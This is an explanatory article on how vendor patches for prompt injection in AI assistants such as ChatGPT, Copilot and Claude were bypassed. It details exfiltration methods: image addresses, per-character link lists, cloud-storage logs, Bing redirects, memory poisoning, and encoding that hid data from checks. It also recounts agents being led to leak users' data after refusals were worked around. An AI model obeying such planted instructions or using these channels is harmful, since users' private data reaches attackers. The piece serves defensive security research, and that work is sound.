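# How patches for prompt injection in AI assistants have been bypassed

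## What a prompt injection patch changes and what it leaves in place

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of text-predicting system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. These assistants take instructions in ordinary language, so anyone who can get text in front of the model can try to instruct it. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about these systems, named the attack in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

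Indirect prompt injection, the variant that matters for data theft, hides instructions in content an assistant reads, such as an email or web page, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's search engine. They argued that when a model retrieves outside material while it works, processing that material comes close to running a stranger's program. The attacker can publish a page and wait for a search to find it, send an email that the assistant will later summarise, or trick the user into pasting the text in. Microsoft (2025) notes that a plain text file is enough to carry the instructions, and that white text on a white background hides them from the user on a web page.

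When a researcher shows that planted text can make an assistant leak data, the vendor usually ships a patch that stops the demonstrated attack. In most cases, the patch only closes the route through which the data left, so the model may well follow the next piece of planted text just as readily.

### How an assistant leaks data

An attacker can use prompt injection to leak private data only if the assistant has access to that data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its usual name. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, because the attacker then has no private data to take, no way to give the assistant instructions, or no way to get the data out.

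Many products have two of the three from the day a customer switches them on. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has reported such flaws to most of the large vendors, makes this point about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version sold to offices, in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* on his blog, Embrace The Red. Copilot reads the user's email, chats and shared documents. An inbox contains private data, and it also contains untrusted content because anyone can send an email to it.

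That leaves the exfiltration channel, which is any means by which data the assistant can read reaches an outside party. The classic example is an image. Chat assistants write their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to create headings, links and images. To include an image, the model writes only a web address, and the user's browser fetches the file from the server named in that address. The address can also carry data. The browser sends all of it to the server, including any extra text at the end, and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains.

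The planted text directs the model to find something in the user's data, such as a password in an old email, and to write an image address containing it. When the browser tries to load the image, the attacker can read the password in their server's log, without the user clicking anything. Roman Samoilenko published an early version of the attack on ChatGPT in spring 2023, using a one-pixel image (Willison, 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*).

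Images are the most convenient channel for leaking data, but Microsoft also lists links that the user has to click and tools that can write directly to a public place, such as an open code repository. Its last category is the covert channel, where an outsider can observe whether the assistant used a tool. Each observation conveys one bit, and an attacker can collect more by repeating the attack.

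By June 2025 Willison had listed fourteen products in which he had seen the exploit since April 2023, including Slack, Amazon Q, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS. Three were Google's: Bard in November 2023, NotebookLM in April 2024 and AI Studio in August 2024. He wrote that vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by locking down the exfiltration channel.

### Why vendors patch the way out

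People want assistants that can work with their private data and with outside content. A vendor can narrow access to both, and Microsoft recommends fine-grained permissions for this purpose, but an email assistant has to read email to be useful. The obvious remaining target would be the injection itself, which means stopping the model from obeying text that didn't come from the user.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database cannot mistake one for the other, whatever the input contains. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why no one has found a counterpart for language models. A model receives commands and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. It has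 no separate place for commands, so training and warning labels can encourage it to distinguish them from data but cannot enforce the distinction. He doubts that prompt injection will ever be mitigated as fully as SQL injection, and he is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a confidentiality policy that forbade disclosure "in any form" cut the tested model's leak rate from 31.9% to zero. Under a policy that named specific behaviours but omitted the catch-all, the leak rate was 48.8%. In the same tests, a separate detector used only to recognise injections flagged every reworded version and raised no false alarms. That is somewhat encouraging, but the researchers wrote those rewordings themselves, and an attacker who knows about the detector can keep writing new ones.

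Models have also become much harder to fool. In the summer of 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software rather than the user approves the agent's actions. None succeeded. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, wanted more independent confirmation. By the statistical rule of three, no successes in 720 independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, which matters because an attacker can send thousands of emails. That figure also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and attackers choose their own wording.

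Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which lower the chance that an attack works, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Training and detectors are probabilistic. Checks on outgoing requests can be deterministic, because ordinary code can compare each request with a rule before sending it and get the same result every time. Willison reports in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that GitHub patched the assistant this way, by disabling Markdown images from untrusted domains. Rehberger calls external communication "the only part of this system that is realistically enforceable", which is why most mitigations target it.

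OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes combining safety training with a check on outgoing addresses. According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. When an attack does deceive the model, the check either blocks the transmission or shows the user what would be sent and asks for consent. OpenAI's account of its own product gives no failure rate for either defense. Microsoft's guidance for developers is also based on the expectation that some attacks will succeed.

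OpenAI claims only that its address check guards against the quiet leak of user data through the address itself. It expressly does not promise that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. An assistant that can send mail or run code might still send phishing links to the user's colleagues or run the attacker's code. Even for leaks, the check covers only the requests that pass through it, and it depends on a correct rule. An allowlist, which refuses all destinations except those listed, can fail when a permitted site forwards the visitor somewhere else, as many legitimate sites do.

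Two years before OpenAI published that account, *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) predicted "a cat and mouse game" in which OpenAI would block leaks and attackers would find new ones for as long as ChatGPT could open arbitrary addresses.

### Point fixes, class-level fixes and bypasses

A point fix blocks one demonstrated route and leaves the assistant's tendency to follow injected instructions in place. A class-level fix is meant to block every route of a given kind, whatever the wording or destination. Whether a patch is class-level depends largely on how broadly the vendor defines the kind. GitHub's patch covers images from every untrusted domain, however the attacker phrases the request, so it is class-level for images, but it doesn't cover clickable links. Microsoft says it considers the general class of each reported issue, including variants,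 and gives the example of blocking certain untrusted links after it had blocked a Markdown image leak.

A bypass is a new attack that defeats or avoids a control deployed against an earlier attack. Bypasses are also common in ordinary software security, and *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reconstructs one in PraisonAI, an agent framework that could load tools (code an agent may call) by more than one path. After a vulnerability report, the maintainers guarded the import of local tools in two files but left an equivalent import in another file unguarded. The public vulnerability catalogue now lists that gap under its own number as a bypass of the first patch. Replaying the original attack against version 4.6.31 would have suggested that the problem was fixed, but the second path stayed open until version 4.6.32.

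For AI assistants, flaws have come back after a patch in four ways:

- The same check fails against another input. Anthropic let Claude open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul got personal details out through a chain of such links, and Anthropic has since removed that last permission.
- Attackers use another channel after the first one closes. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, restricts connections to outside services, but Check Point Research escaped it through pop-up windows from a preview panel. OpenAI has patched the flaw, as reported in TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.
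- The fix never reaches some client or product. OpenAI introduced url_safe, ChatGPT's check on link and image addresses, in December 2023, yet the macOS and iOS apps went without it for a time, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.
- The same flaw appears in a new feature. When Microsoft 365 Copilot gained a panel for previewing web pages, the panel stripped out image tags but still loaded fonts from outside servers, and a font's address can carry data as well as an image's can. Microsoft fixed this in March 2026.

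A check that fails against a new input needs a better rule, while a client that never received the check only needs the existing rule. Rehberger regards the second problem as a typical engineering challenge, in which a good mitigation exists but not every developer in the company knows about it or uses it.

Several researchers often probe the same product in the same months, so counting bypasses also requires attention to dates. A finding counts as a bypass of a patch only if someone reported it after the patch shipped or if it worked against the patch. Rehberger's ways around url_safe qualify because he reported them to OpenAI in October 2024, ten months after the check appeared, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. The attack in *ZombieAgent*, which the security company Radware reported on 26 September 2025, also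 qualifies. OpenAI had by then barred ChatGPT from altering the links it opened, but Radware's method still got data out, so it counts regardless of the exact day the rule took effect.

Overlapping reports are labeled as such and do not add to the count of failed patches. Samoilenko found ChatGPT's image leak at the end of March 2023, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later, as he wrote in *ChatGPT Plugins*. OpenAI had no fix in place for either of them to bypass, so this is one flaw with two discoverers. The Copilot preview flaw was part of a batch of five reports that Rehberger filed within a few weeks in late 2025, and the batch does not count as five failed patches.

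Some of the dates are uncertain. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Rehberger was told on 15 June 2023 that Microsoft had fixed the image leak in Bing Chat, but his later post on OpenAI's mitigations dates the fix to May. A difference of a few weeks rarely affects whether something counts as a bypass, but it makes any figure for how long a patch held approximate.

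## The web address check in ChatGPT and the ways around it

OpenAI took about eight months to act on ChatGPT's image leak. Rehberger reported it in early April 2023, by email because the company had no bug bounty programme yet, and he recalled on Embrace The Red that there was little appetite to fix it. Meanwhile, OpenAI added plugins, web browsing, a tool that runs code, and GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. Rehberger thought each release increased the risk. In December 2023 he demonstrated the attack live on a consenting victim, using a GPT built to steal data, and it still worked, sending the conversation to his server. The next morning he found that OpenAI had started checking image addresses, as he described in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*.

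### How url_safe worked

Several parts of a web address can carry hidden data. The domain names the site. A subdomain is a label in front of the domain, and the domain's owner can create as many as they like. The path follows the domain and usually points to a page or file. Some addresses end with parameters, which are extra values.

OpenAI's check, url_safe, ran between the moment the model wrote an image address and the moment the user's browser requested it:

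1. The model writes an answer containing an image address, and OpenAI's server sends the answer to the client, meaning the web page or app where the user reads it.
2. Before loading the image, the client sends the address to url_safe on OpenAI's servers.
3. url_safe applies OpenAI's rules to the address and returns a verdict of safe or not safe.
4. The client loads the image only if the verdict is safe. Otherwise the attacker's server receives nothing.

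The second step does send any stolen data in the address, but only to OpenAI, which already has the conversation. The check later covered ordinary links too, and ChatGPT left any link that failed out of its answer.

Rehberger suspected that OpenAI put the check in the client so that answers could keep appearing word by word. But this meant every app needed its own version of the check.

OpenAI didn't publish the rules for url_safe, so researchers had to submit addresses and see what came back. A Content Security Policy, by contrast, lists the sites a page may load from, and anyone can read it in the browser. Within hours of url_safe's launch, Rehberger tried 36 image addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, which was enough to send the word "hi" in two requests. He couldn't work out why the address for "a" passed and the one for "d" didn't. This bypass leaked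 data slowly, and OpenAI could have spotted the run of near-identical requests in its logs. Rehberger suggested allowing only a handful of images per answer.

Two security companies later pieced together more of the rules. The fuller account is Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, written soon after ChatGPT gained its memory feature, which stores facts about the user between chats. Imperva found that:

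- An address passed if it had already appeared in the conversation.
- A bare domain passed, as long as it had no subdomain, path or parameters.
- An unfamiliar subdomain failed, probably because it can carry data. A few domains were exempt, including google.com, where any subdomain passed.
- On openai.com, any subdomain, path or parameter passed.

In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* gave a similar list, concluding that url_safe weighed the domain, the subdomain, the parameters and the content of the conversation. Both companies inferred the rules from outside, more than a year apart, and OpenAI may have changed details in between. On either account, an address with room for private data could pass if it had appeared in the conversation before or belonged to a domain that OpenAI trusted.

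### Addresses already in the conversation

The model can't have put stolen data into an address that was in the conversation before it wrote its answer. But an attacker can plant several addresses in advance and learn something from which one the model requests.

Imperva examined url_safe, ChatGPT's web address check, while studying what attackers could do after briefly breaking into someone's account. It had found flaws in ChatGPT's website that let an attacker steal an access token, but the token expired after about two and a half days. Custom instructions, the standing preferences that ChatGPT applies to every chat, don't expire, so an attacker who edited them could keep influencing ChatGPT's answers long afterwards. The text that url_safe searched included these instructions. According to Imperva, it was a plain text search, so a submitted string passed if it occurred anywhere in what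 the user had supplied, even if it wasn't a valid address.

The attacker could therefore list one fixed address per character in the custom instructions and, whenever the user mentioned a password, have the model load the images for its characters in order. The attacker could also supply a single long address and have the model request only the first part of it, with the length of that part standing for a character. Every shortened address passed the plain text search because it appeared within the long one.

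Imperva also found that an attacker could exploit the bare-domain rule by buying a separate domain for each character. At one or two dollars each, domains for every letter and digit would cost less than $100.

ChatGPT's browsing tool opened an address only if it appeared in the user's prompt. In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, Gregory Schwartzman got around this check by hiding a request in a long piece of code that a victim might paste into the chat. The request listed several prepared addresses, one for each age bracket, and ChatGPT opened the one that matched the user. Schwartzman notes that the user need not have stated an age, since a remark about expecting to retire in five years would be enough for the model to choose.

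He also extracted longer values, such as a postal code, because the browsing tool accepted shortened versions of the prepared addresses, as url_safe did. ChatGPT didn't open the same address twice, probably because it cached pages, and it opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited the leak to ten characters.

OpenAI's bug bounty programme classed Schwartzman's report as not applicable. MITRE, which runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, declined to give the flaw a number because ChatGPT is a web application that customers don't control. He then published his findings in June 2024. He expected a more careful check to stop the shortened addresses, and the ban on altered links that Radware encountered in 2025 should do that. Even under such a ban, the model can convey the information by choosing among several addresses.

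These leaks are much slower than the original one, in which a single image address could hold a whole passage of conversation. Imperva's researcher thought OpenAI was moving in the right direction because it had become significantly harder to steal a lot of data without being noticed. However, a slow leak can still expose short pieces of sensitive data, such as a password or a date of birth.

### Trusted sites whose customers can read the logs

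Rehberger's next bypass avoided the speed limit. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes his earlier attack on the macOS app, which planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory so that it sent out everything the user typed in every later chat. In September 2024 OpenAI stopped the sending by adding url_safe to the macOS and iOS apps. A website could still write to ChatGPT's memory, though, so an attacker only needed an address that url_safe would accept.

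He looked for a domain that url_safe accepted, that could receive data through an ordinary page or image request, and that let the attacker see the data received. url_safe accepted GitHub, the code-sharing site, so he used it to feed new instructions to a compromised ChatGPT. He couldn't use it to get data out, because only Microsoft, which owns GitHub, can read GitHub's server logs.

Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's cloud service for storing files, met all three. Anyone can open an account there, and each account gets its own subdomain on a Microsoft domain that url_safe accepted. The account owner can also log every request for its files, including any parameters. The attacker puts a harmless image in the account and has the model request it with the user's data added to the end of the address. url_safe allows the request, and the data appears in the attacker's log.

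OpenAI had treated the domain's owner as the party who would receive the data. On a hosting service, the company that runs the service owns the domain, but the data goes to whichever customer the address names. url_safe had a rule against unfamiliar subdomains that would have blocked the attack, but OpenAI had evidently exempted this domain from it, as it had google.com. Rehberger also found that url_safe accepted apache.org, another domain whose logs he could read.

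The model could extend the storage address freely, unlike Imperva's fixed addresses, so a single request could carry a long piece of text. That makes this the most serious of the url_safe bypasses. Rehberger reported it to OpenAI in early October 2024 and presented it at Black Hat Europe that December. On 6 January 2025 he published the details as wunderwuzzi in *AI Domination*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He recommended that OpenAI revisit url_safe, ask users before saving memories, and stop ChatGPT from using tools automatically once a chat contains untrusted content.

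The same hole was still open when Rehberger wrote about it again on 1 August 2025 (date from Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*). It now exposed more, because ChatGPT placed material from the user's recent conversations in its system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's message. Instructions hidden in a PDF could make the model copy that history into an image address. Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that he had asked OpenAI about the status of the fix several times over the previous month and had heard nothing. He withheld the wording of the attack. This time he also asked OpenAI to publish the list of safe domains and to let business customers set their own. He noticed that the call to url_safe was no longer visible in the client and took this as a sign that OpenAI was working on it.

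Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, used the same hole within days. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) dates Zenity's disclosure to 6 August 2025. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack through Connectors, a feature that lets ChatGPT search a user's Google Drive and other accounts. Zenity hid instructions in a document in one-pixel white text. When asked to summarise the document, ChatGPT searched the user's Drive for API keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in to services.

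Zenity first tried to send the keys to a general-purpose service for capturing web requests, but url_safe blocked the attempt. Zenity then switched to Azure Blob Storage and received the keys. The failed first attempt is decent evidence that url_safe stopped attackers who hadn't found a trusted domain.

Rehberger reported the storage bypass ten months before Zenity, which presents it as its own discovery while crediting him with the image route. Zenity's work does show how much more useful the flaw became to attackers once ChatGPT could search a user's files.

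Willison advises anyone who allowlists whole domains to watch for those where an attacker can host a logging page. He gives a second example from OpenAI, whose coding agent, Codex, offered a ready-made list of permitted domains that included a Microsoft cloud domain where anyone can rent a server.

### Trusted sites that forward visitors elsewhere

Tenable's bypass also relied on a domain that url_safe always accepted, in this case bing.com, Microsoft's search engine. Each link in Bing's search results goes to a Bing address, which records the click and forwards the browser to the destination. Security people call a link like this an open redirect when outsiders can decide where it leads. Bing creates one of these links for each site in its search index, and Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* calls the arrangement "essentially an open redirect as a service".

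An attacker could therefore publish a page, wait for Bing to index it, and collect the Bing link that redirected to it. url_safe approved the link because it checked only the first address, which was on bing.com, and the browser then followed the redirect to the attacker's server. Imperva had warned in its write-up that any redirect on an exempt domain would get around the check.

The attack was much slower than Rehberger's because an attacker can't alter a Bing link. The model could attach any text to the end of a storage address, but Bing generates each link in advance with a fixed destination, so the model can't add data to it. The owner of a fixed link learns only that somebody requested it.

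Tenable got around this by having Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet, which gave it one link per letter. To send "Hello", ChatGPT displayed five images in a row, one for each letter, and Tenable's server received a request for H, then E, and so on. As with Imperva's fixed addresses, all the information was in the choice and order of the links.

Browser behavior also causes problems. Rehberger pointed out that a browser may reuse an image it has already loaded instead of requesting it again, which would lose the second L in "Hello", and that requests can arrive out of order.

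None of this matters for phishing, where an attacker needs only one working link to a malicious site, and Bing's links provided one under a trusted name.

Tenable sent OpenAI the full report on 10 December 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it the same day. On 3 January 2025 OpenAI added another person to the email thread. Tenable asked for updates on five more dates up to 4 March, then published the advisory with the bypass marked as unresolved.

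Tenable's report overlapped with Rehberger's, which OpenAI had received in early October. Tenable acknowledges his work in the advisory and says it learned of it only after sending its own report. The two attacks used different domains and mechanisms, so they are separate bypasses, but both defeated the version of url_safe that trusted whole domains.

### Which findings OpenAI confirmed as fixed

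OpenAI has confirmed very little about particular bypasses. The dates that exist come mostly from the researchers.

| Flaw | When OpenAI heard of it | What is known about a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened versions of a known address | By June 2024 | Radware found in 2025 that ChatGPT opened addresses only exactly as provided |
| Trusted storage with readable logs | Early October 2024 | Rehberger says changes around August 2025 stopped it |
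| Bing redirect links | 10 December 2024 | Unresolved in Tenable's advisory; no later confirmation for this flaw |
| Questions submitted automatically from a link | 15 April 2025 | OpenAI told Tenable on 11 July 2025 that it had made changes |

The last of these, the only one with a dated statement from OpenAI, was mainly a flaw in how ChatGPT handled links to itself, not in url_safe. A link to ChatGPT can include a question, and ChatGPT submitted that question as soon as the page opened, so an attacker who got someone to click the link could choose the user's first message. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the company on 30 April that a fix had reached all users. On 6 May Tenable found that the attack still worked. OpenAI then asked for more details and ideas for a fix, and spent two more months on the problem.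 On 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI replied that it had improved the behaviour of "safe_url" and added protections against automatic submission.

"safe_url" is presumably url_safe. If so, OpenAI was changing the check in the summer of 2025, which fits Rehberger's estimate that his attacks stopped working around August. But the reply doesn't mention Bing links or cloud storage, and Rehberger still described the storage hole as open on 1 August, so the July change probably didn't close it. OpenAI may have altered url_safe in stages over those months. In that case, the storage bypass lasted about ten months from the day Rehberger reported it. ChatGPT may have trusted the storage domain since url_safe launched in December 2023.

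The Bing links are harder to date. Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, but its November 2025 post says that several of its findings still worked on GPT-5. One of the GPT-5 demonstrations used the url_safe bypass to extract private data. Tenable doesn't explain why the new model made so little difference, but one possible reason is that url_safe is ordinary code that runs outside the model. Replacing the model doesn't change the list of domains that url_safe accepts, so a Bing link would pass whichever model wrote it.

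That left the new model to resist the planted instructions, and it didn't. ChatGPT uses a separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT can't see the user's memories or conversation, so a malicious page shouldn't be able to make it leak them. But its answer goes into the main conversation, and Tenable got it to end that answer with new instructions. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT read those instructions as part of the conversation and followed them. The separation relied on SearchGPT's output being harmless, even though the attacker's page could influence that output.

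Tenable gives no date for its GPT-5 tests. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about when Rehberger saw his own attacks fail, so Tenable may have tested just before the changes took full effect. The Bing links may also have still worked after the changes, because a rule against changing an address does not block a fixed link that the model requests unchanged.

By November OpenAI had fixed some of Tenable's seven findings, according to Tenable and SecurityWeek. Tenable's advisory on the automatically submitted question records a fix, but its advisories on the Bing links and on planted memories do not. This is weak evidence that those two flaws are still open, because Tenable may not have updated the pages. In the memory case, Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* recounts that OpenAI staff kept referring the company to the bug bounty site, which Tenable said it could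 not use, before one of them accepted the report by email.

In January 2026, OpenAI named redirects as one reason lists of trusted sites fail, since a check that looks only at the first domain can approve a request that ends up with the attacker. This accurately describes Tenable's bypass, though OpenAI doesn't name Tenable or Bing.

It also objected that people visit far more sites than any list could hold, so a strict list produces constant warnings, which users learn to click through. This may help explain why OpenAI had trusted such broad domains, since each extra domain on the list meant fewer broken images and complaints.

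OpenAI's argument about redirects doesn't apply to Rehberger's storage bypass, where the request went to the trusted domain and stayed there. The rule that replaced the list should still stop that bypass. ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already seen that exact address in public, and the crawler would not have seen one with someone's chat history attached. OpenAI's post doesn't give the rule's start date or name the reported attacks it was meant to stop. Rehberger identifies the rule with the August 2025 changes.

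A test in early 2026 raises some doubt about how widely OpenAI applies the rule. In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, Yang, Na and Choi (2026) hid instructions in a web page and asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, to summarise it. On 3 February, six days after OpenAI's post, ChatGPT requested a page on their server with a made-up user's full date of birth in its address. No crawler should have seen that address before, so the rule should have stopped the request. The researchers don't discuss the address check, give a success rate for the whole attack, or say whether they reported the leak to OpenAI. The request may have gone through a part of ChatGPT that the check doesn't cover, or the check may have allowed it for a reason OpenAI hasn't published.

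## From fixed links to publicly known links: ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

ChatGPT's url_safe check applied when a user's browser or app was about to load an image or show a link. By 2025 ChatGPT was also opening web pages from OpenAI's servers, and those requests never pass through the user's device.

Deep Research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, is a ChatGPT mode that reads web pages and files for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Users can also connect it to accounts such as Gmail and GitHub so that it can read their own material. Gmail and web search together give it all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

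### ShadowLeak

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on this combination. The attacker sends an email that looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, with instructions hidden in its formatting code. The attack starts when the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's mail. In Radware's demonstration, the agent read the planted email along with a genuine one containing an employee's name and home address. It put both details into a web address on the researchers' server and opened it. ChatGPT didn't ask the user for confirmation and showed nothing on the screen.

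Radware needed several attempts to get this far. The agent refused a plain request to send personal data and one that the email presented as the user's own. It searched the web for a suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers learned which tools the agent had by asking it, and they used the reasoning it displayed to work out where each attempt had failed. Later attempts got the agent to open the address, but sometimes without the data attached.

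The version that worked included an instruction to encode the data first, supposedly to keep it secure. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't give the number of tests. It thinks the model encoded the data before passing the request to the software that opens pages, so that software received only a meaningless string. Radware inferred this from outside the system, and the model may simply have treated encoding as a sensible precaution. Either way, the protection relied on detecting personal data in an address, and encoding hid that data.

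A company's firewalls and monitoring software can't detect this kind of leak because the request goes straight from OpenAI's cloud to the attacker, without passing through the company's network or computers. Radware also found no restriction on where the agent could send data, whereas url_safe limited images to domains that OpenAI trusted. In 2024, Schwartzman had found that ChatGPT's ordinary browsing tool opened only addresses from the user's prompt, so Deep Research seems to have launched without a limit that an older feature already had.

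Radware called ShadowLeak the first purely server-side leak of sensitive data. Schwartzman's attack had also sent data through ChatGPT's browsing tool, but it required the user to paste in a long piece of text, while for ShadowLeak an email was enough. Radware demonstrated the attack only through Gmail, but expects the same method to work through any connected source that contains text from other people, such as calendar invitations, Teams messages and shared files.

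### When OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, the platform that handles OpenAI's bug bounty reports, and sent a more reliable version the next day. Published accounts differ on when OpenAI fixed it:

- Radware's technical post says that OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the company, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September.
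- The press release from Radware (2025) gives only 3 September, as the day OpenAI notified the company of the fix.
- The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* has OpenAI saying by early August that it had fixed the flaw, which conflicts with Radware's statement that it heard nothing then.

The fix probably came in early August, and the notice came on 3 September. Radware had a working attack and presumably saw when it stopped working. An early August fix also matches Rehberger's estimate that OpenAI tightened url_safe around August. The Record probably merged two entries in Radware's timeline. If the fix came in early August, the flaw stayed open for about seven weeks after the report, and Radware waited roughly another month for confirmation.

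A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen anyone exploit the flaw. That is weak evidence that no one did, because Radware also says the attack leaves customers almost nothing to detect. OpenAI's logs would be the place to look, but its statement to The Record doesn't mention them.

### The exact-link rule and ZombieAgent

ShadowLeak required the model to write data into a web address. OpenAI responded with the exact-link rule, which lets ChatGPT open a link only exactly as someone supplied it. When Radware tested the rule, ChatGPT refused to add anything to an address, even when explicitly told to.

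This is a sounder control than trying to recognise personal data. Encoding the data doesn't help an attacker, because an address with anything added to it, readable or not, no longer matches the original. Radware doesn't say whether ordinary code enforced the rule or OpenAI had trained the model to follow it. If it was training, a cleverly worded email might have defeated it, but Radware didn't need to try that.

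The rule still let the model choose which prepared addresses to open, and that choice can carry data, as Schwartzman and Tenable had already shown. Radware's second attack, ZombieAgent, supplied 37 addresses in an email, one for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space. ChatGPT read the email while doing an ordinary Gmail task for the user and opened the addresses that spelled out the data, without altering any of them.

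Radware delivered the list by email and the requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the attack needed no click and avoided the browser problems that had made Tenable's version unreliable. Radware also tried a version that used images in the user's browser and found it less reliable and easier to block.

To keep the characters in order, Radware supplied a separate address for each character at each position in a block of text. Ten positions require 370 addresses. That is a lot for one email, but an attacker can hide them in white text at the bottom of a long thread.

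One of Radware's demonstrations used the leak to spread the attack. ChatGPT sent out the email addresses it found in the user's inbox, and the attacker's server emailed the same planted instructions to each of them. Radware's advisory compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and at one point describes the agent itself forwarding the emails. In the technical post, the attacker's server sends them, so blocking the leak would also stop the spread.

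Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, about seven weeks after the ShadowLeak fix. Three days later it sent an improved version, again claiming 100% success. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September and passed it to OpenAI, which makes this one of the better-supported findings about ChatGPT. The next contact in Radware's timeline came on 28 October, after Radware had asked for an update. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware (2026) announced the flaw on 8 January, claiming that it had affected all ChatGPT models.

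In its advisory, Radware calls AI vendors' guardrails rule-based and reactive, and recommends monitoring an agent's behaviour instead. Radware sells a product for such monitoring. Its own results offer some support for rules, since the exact-link rule worked as OpenAI designed it and forced the attacker to spell out data one character at a time, but the rule covered too little.

### The memory and connector rule

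Radware also bypassed a rule meant to stop attackers from planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory, the feature Rehberger had turned into spyware in 2024.

OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used Connectors, which link it to accounts such as Gmail. This kept attackers from using a malicious email to write to memory. OpenAI had also blocked ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses stored in memory, so attackers couldn't use a planted memory to send data out directly.

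The first restriction covered only one order of events, so ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector. A shared file could also write to memory, because reading a file the user uploads doesn't count as using a connector. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* describes the gap the same way.

Radware used a file to plant two standing instructions. One made ChatGPT look up a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user wrote a message. The other made ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The second restriction didn't apply, evidently because the addresses were in the email and not in memory. The attacker could also change the attack later by sending a different email, without getting another file to the victim.

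OpenAI's rule blocked one path from untrusted text to memory. A rule based on the text's source would have covered more. For instance, ChatGPT could have refused to save memories once a chat contained anything the user didn't write, such as an email, a file or a web page. Asking the user before saving memories, as Rehberger recommended in January 2025, would also have given them a chance to notice the attempt.

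Radware also changed a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading medical advice. Checking outgoing addresses wouldn't prevent this, because nothing leaves ChatGPT except the answer to the user.

### The public-index check

OpenAI published its current rule on 28 January 2026. The public-index check replaces the question of whether a site is trustworthy with the question of whether an exact address was already public. It works in three steps:

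1. A crawler, a program that follows links across the web and records what it finds, builds an index of public addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When ChatGPT is about to fetch a page or image automatically, software compares the full address with the index.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it. If it isn't, ChatGPT either tries another site or shows the user a warning that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

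The crawler therefore shouldn't already have found an address that the model has just built from a user's data. OpenAI says only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain the user's data.

Under the exact-link rule, any link in an email could count as supplied, so an attacker could invent addresses on the day of the attack. The new check limits the attacker to pages that the crawler has already found. Getting pages crawled takes time and leaves public evidence. Tenable had to do much the same with Bing.

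It isn't clear when each rule applied to which part of ChatGPT. Rehberger links the public-index check to changes OpenAI made around August 2025. In September, however, ZombieAgent opened addresses without a warning, even though Radware had made them up and a crawler had probably never seen them. The check may have covered images at first and pages opened from email only later, and the December fix may have been what extended it. This is a guess, because Radware doesn't describe the December change.

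OpenAI guarantees protection only against quiet leaks "through the URL itself" and does not promise that the pages ChatGPT opens are safe. It describes the check as one of several layers of defense, including product controls and monitoring, and expects attackers to keep adapting.

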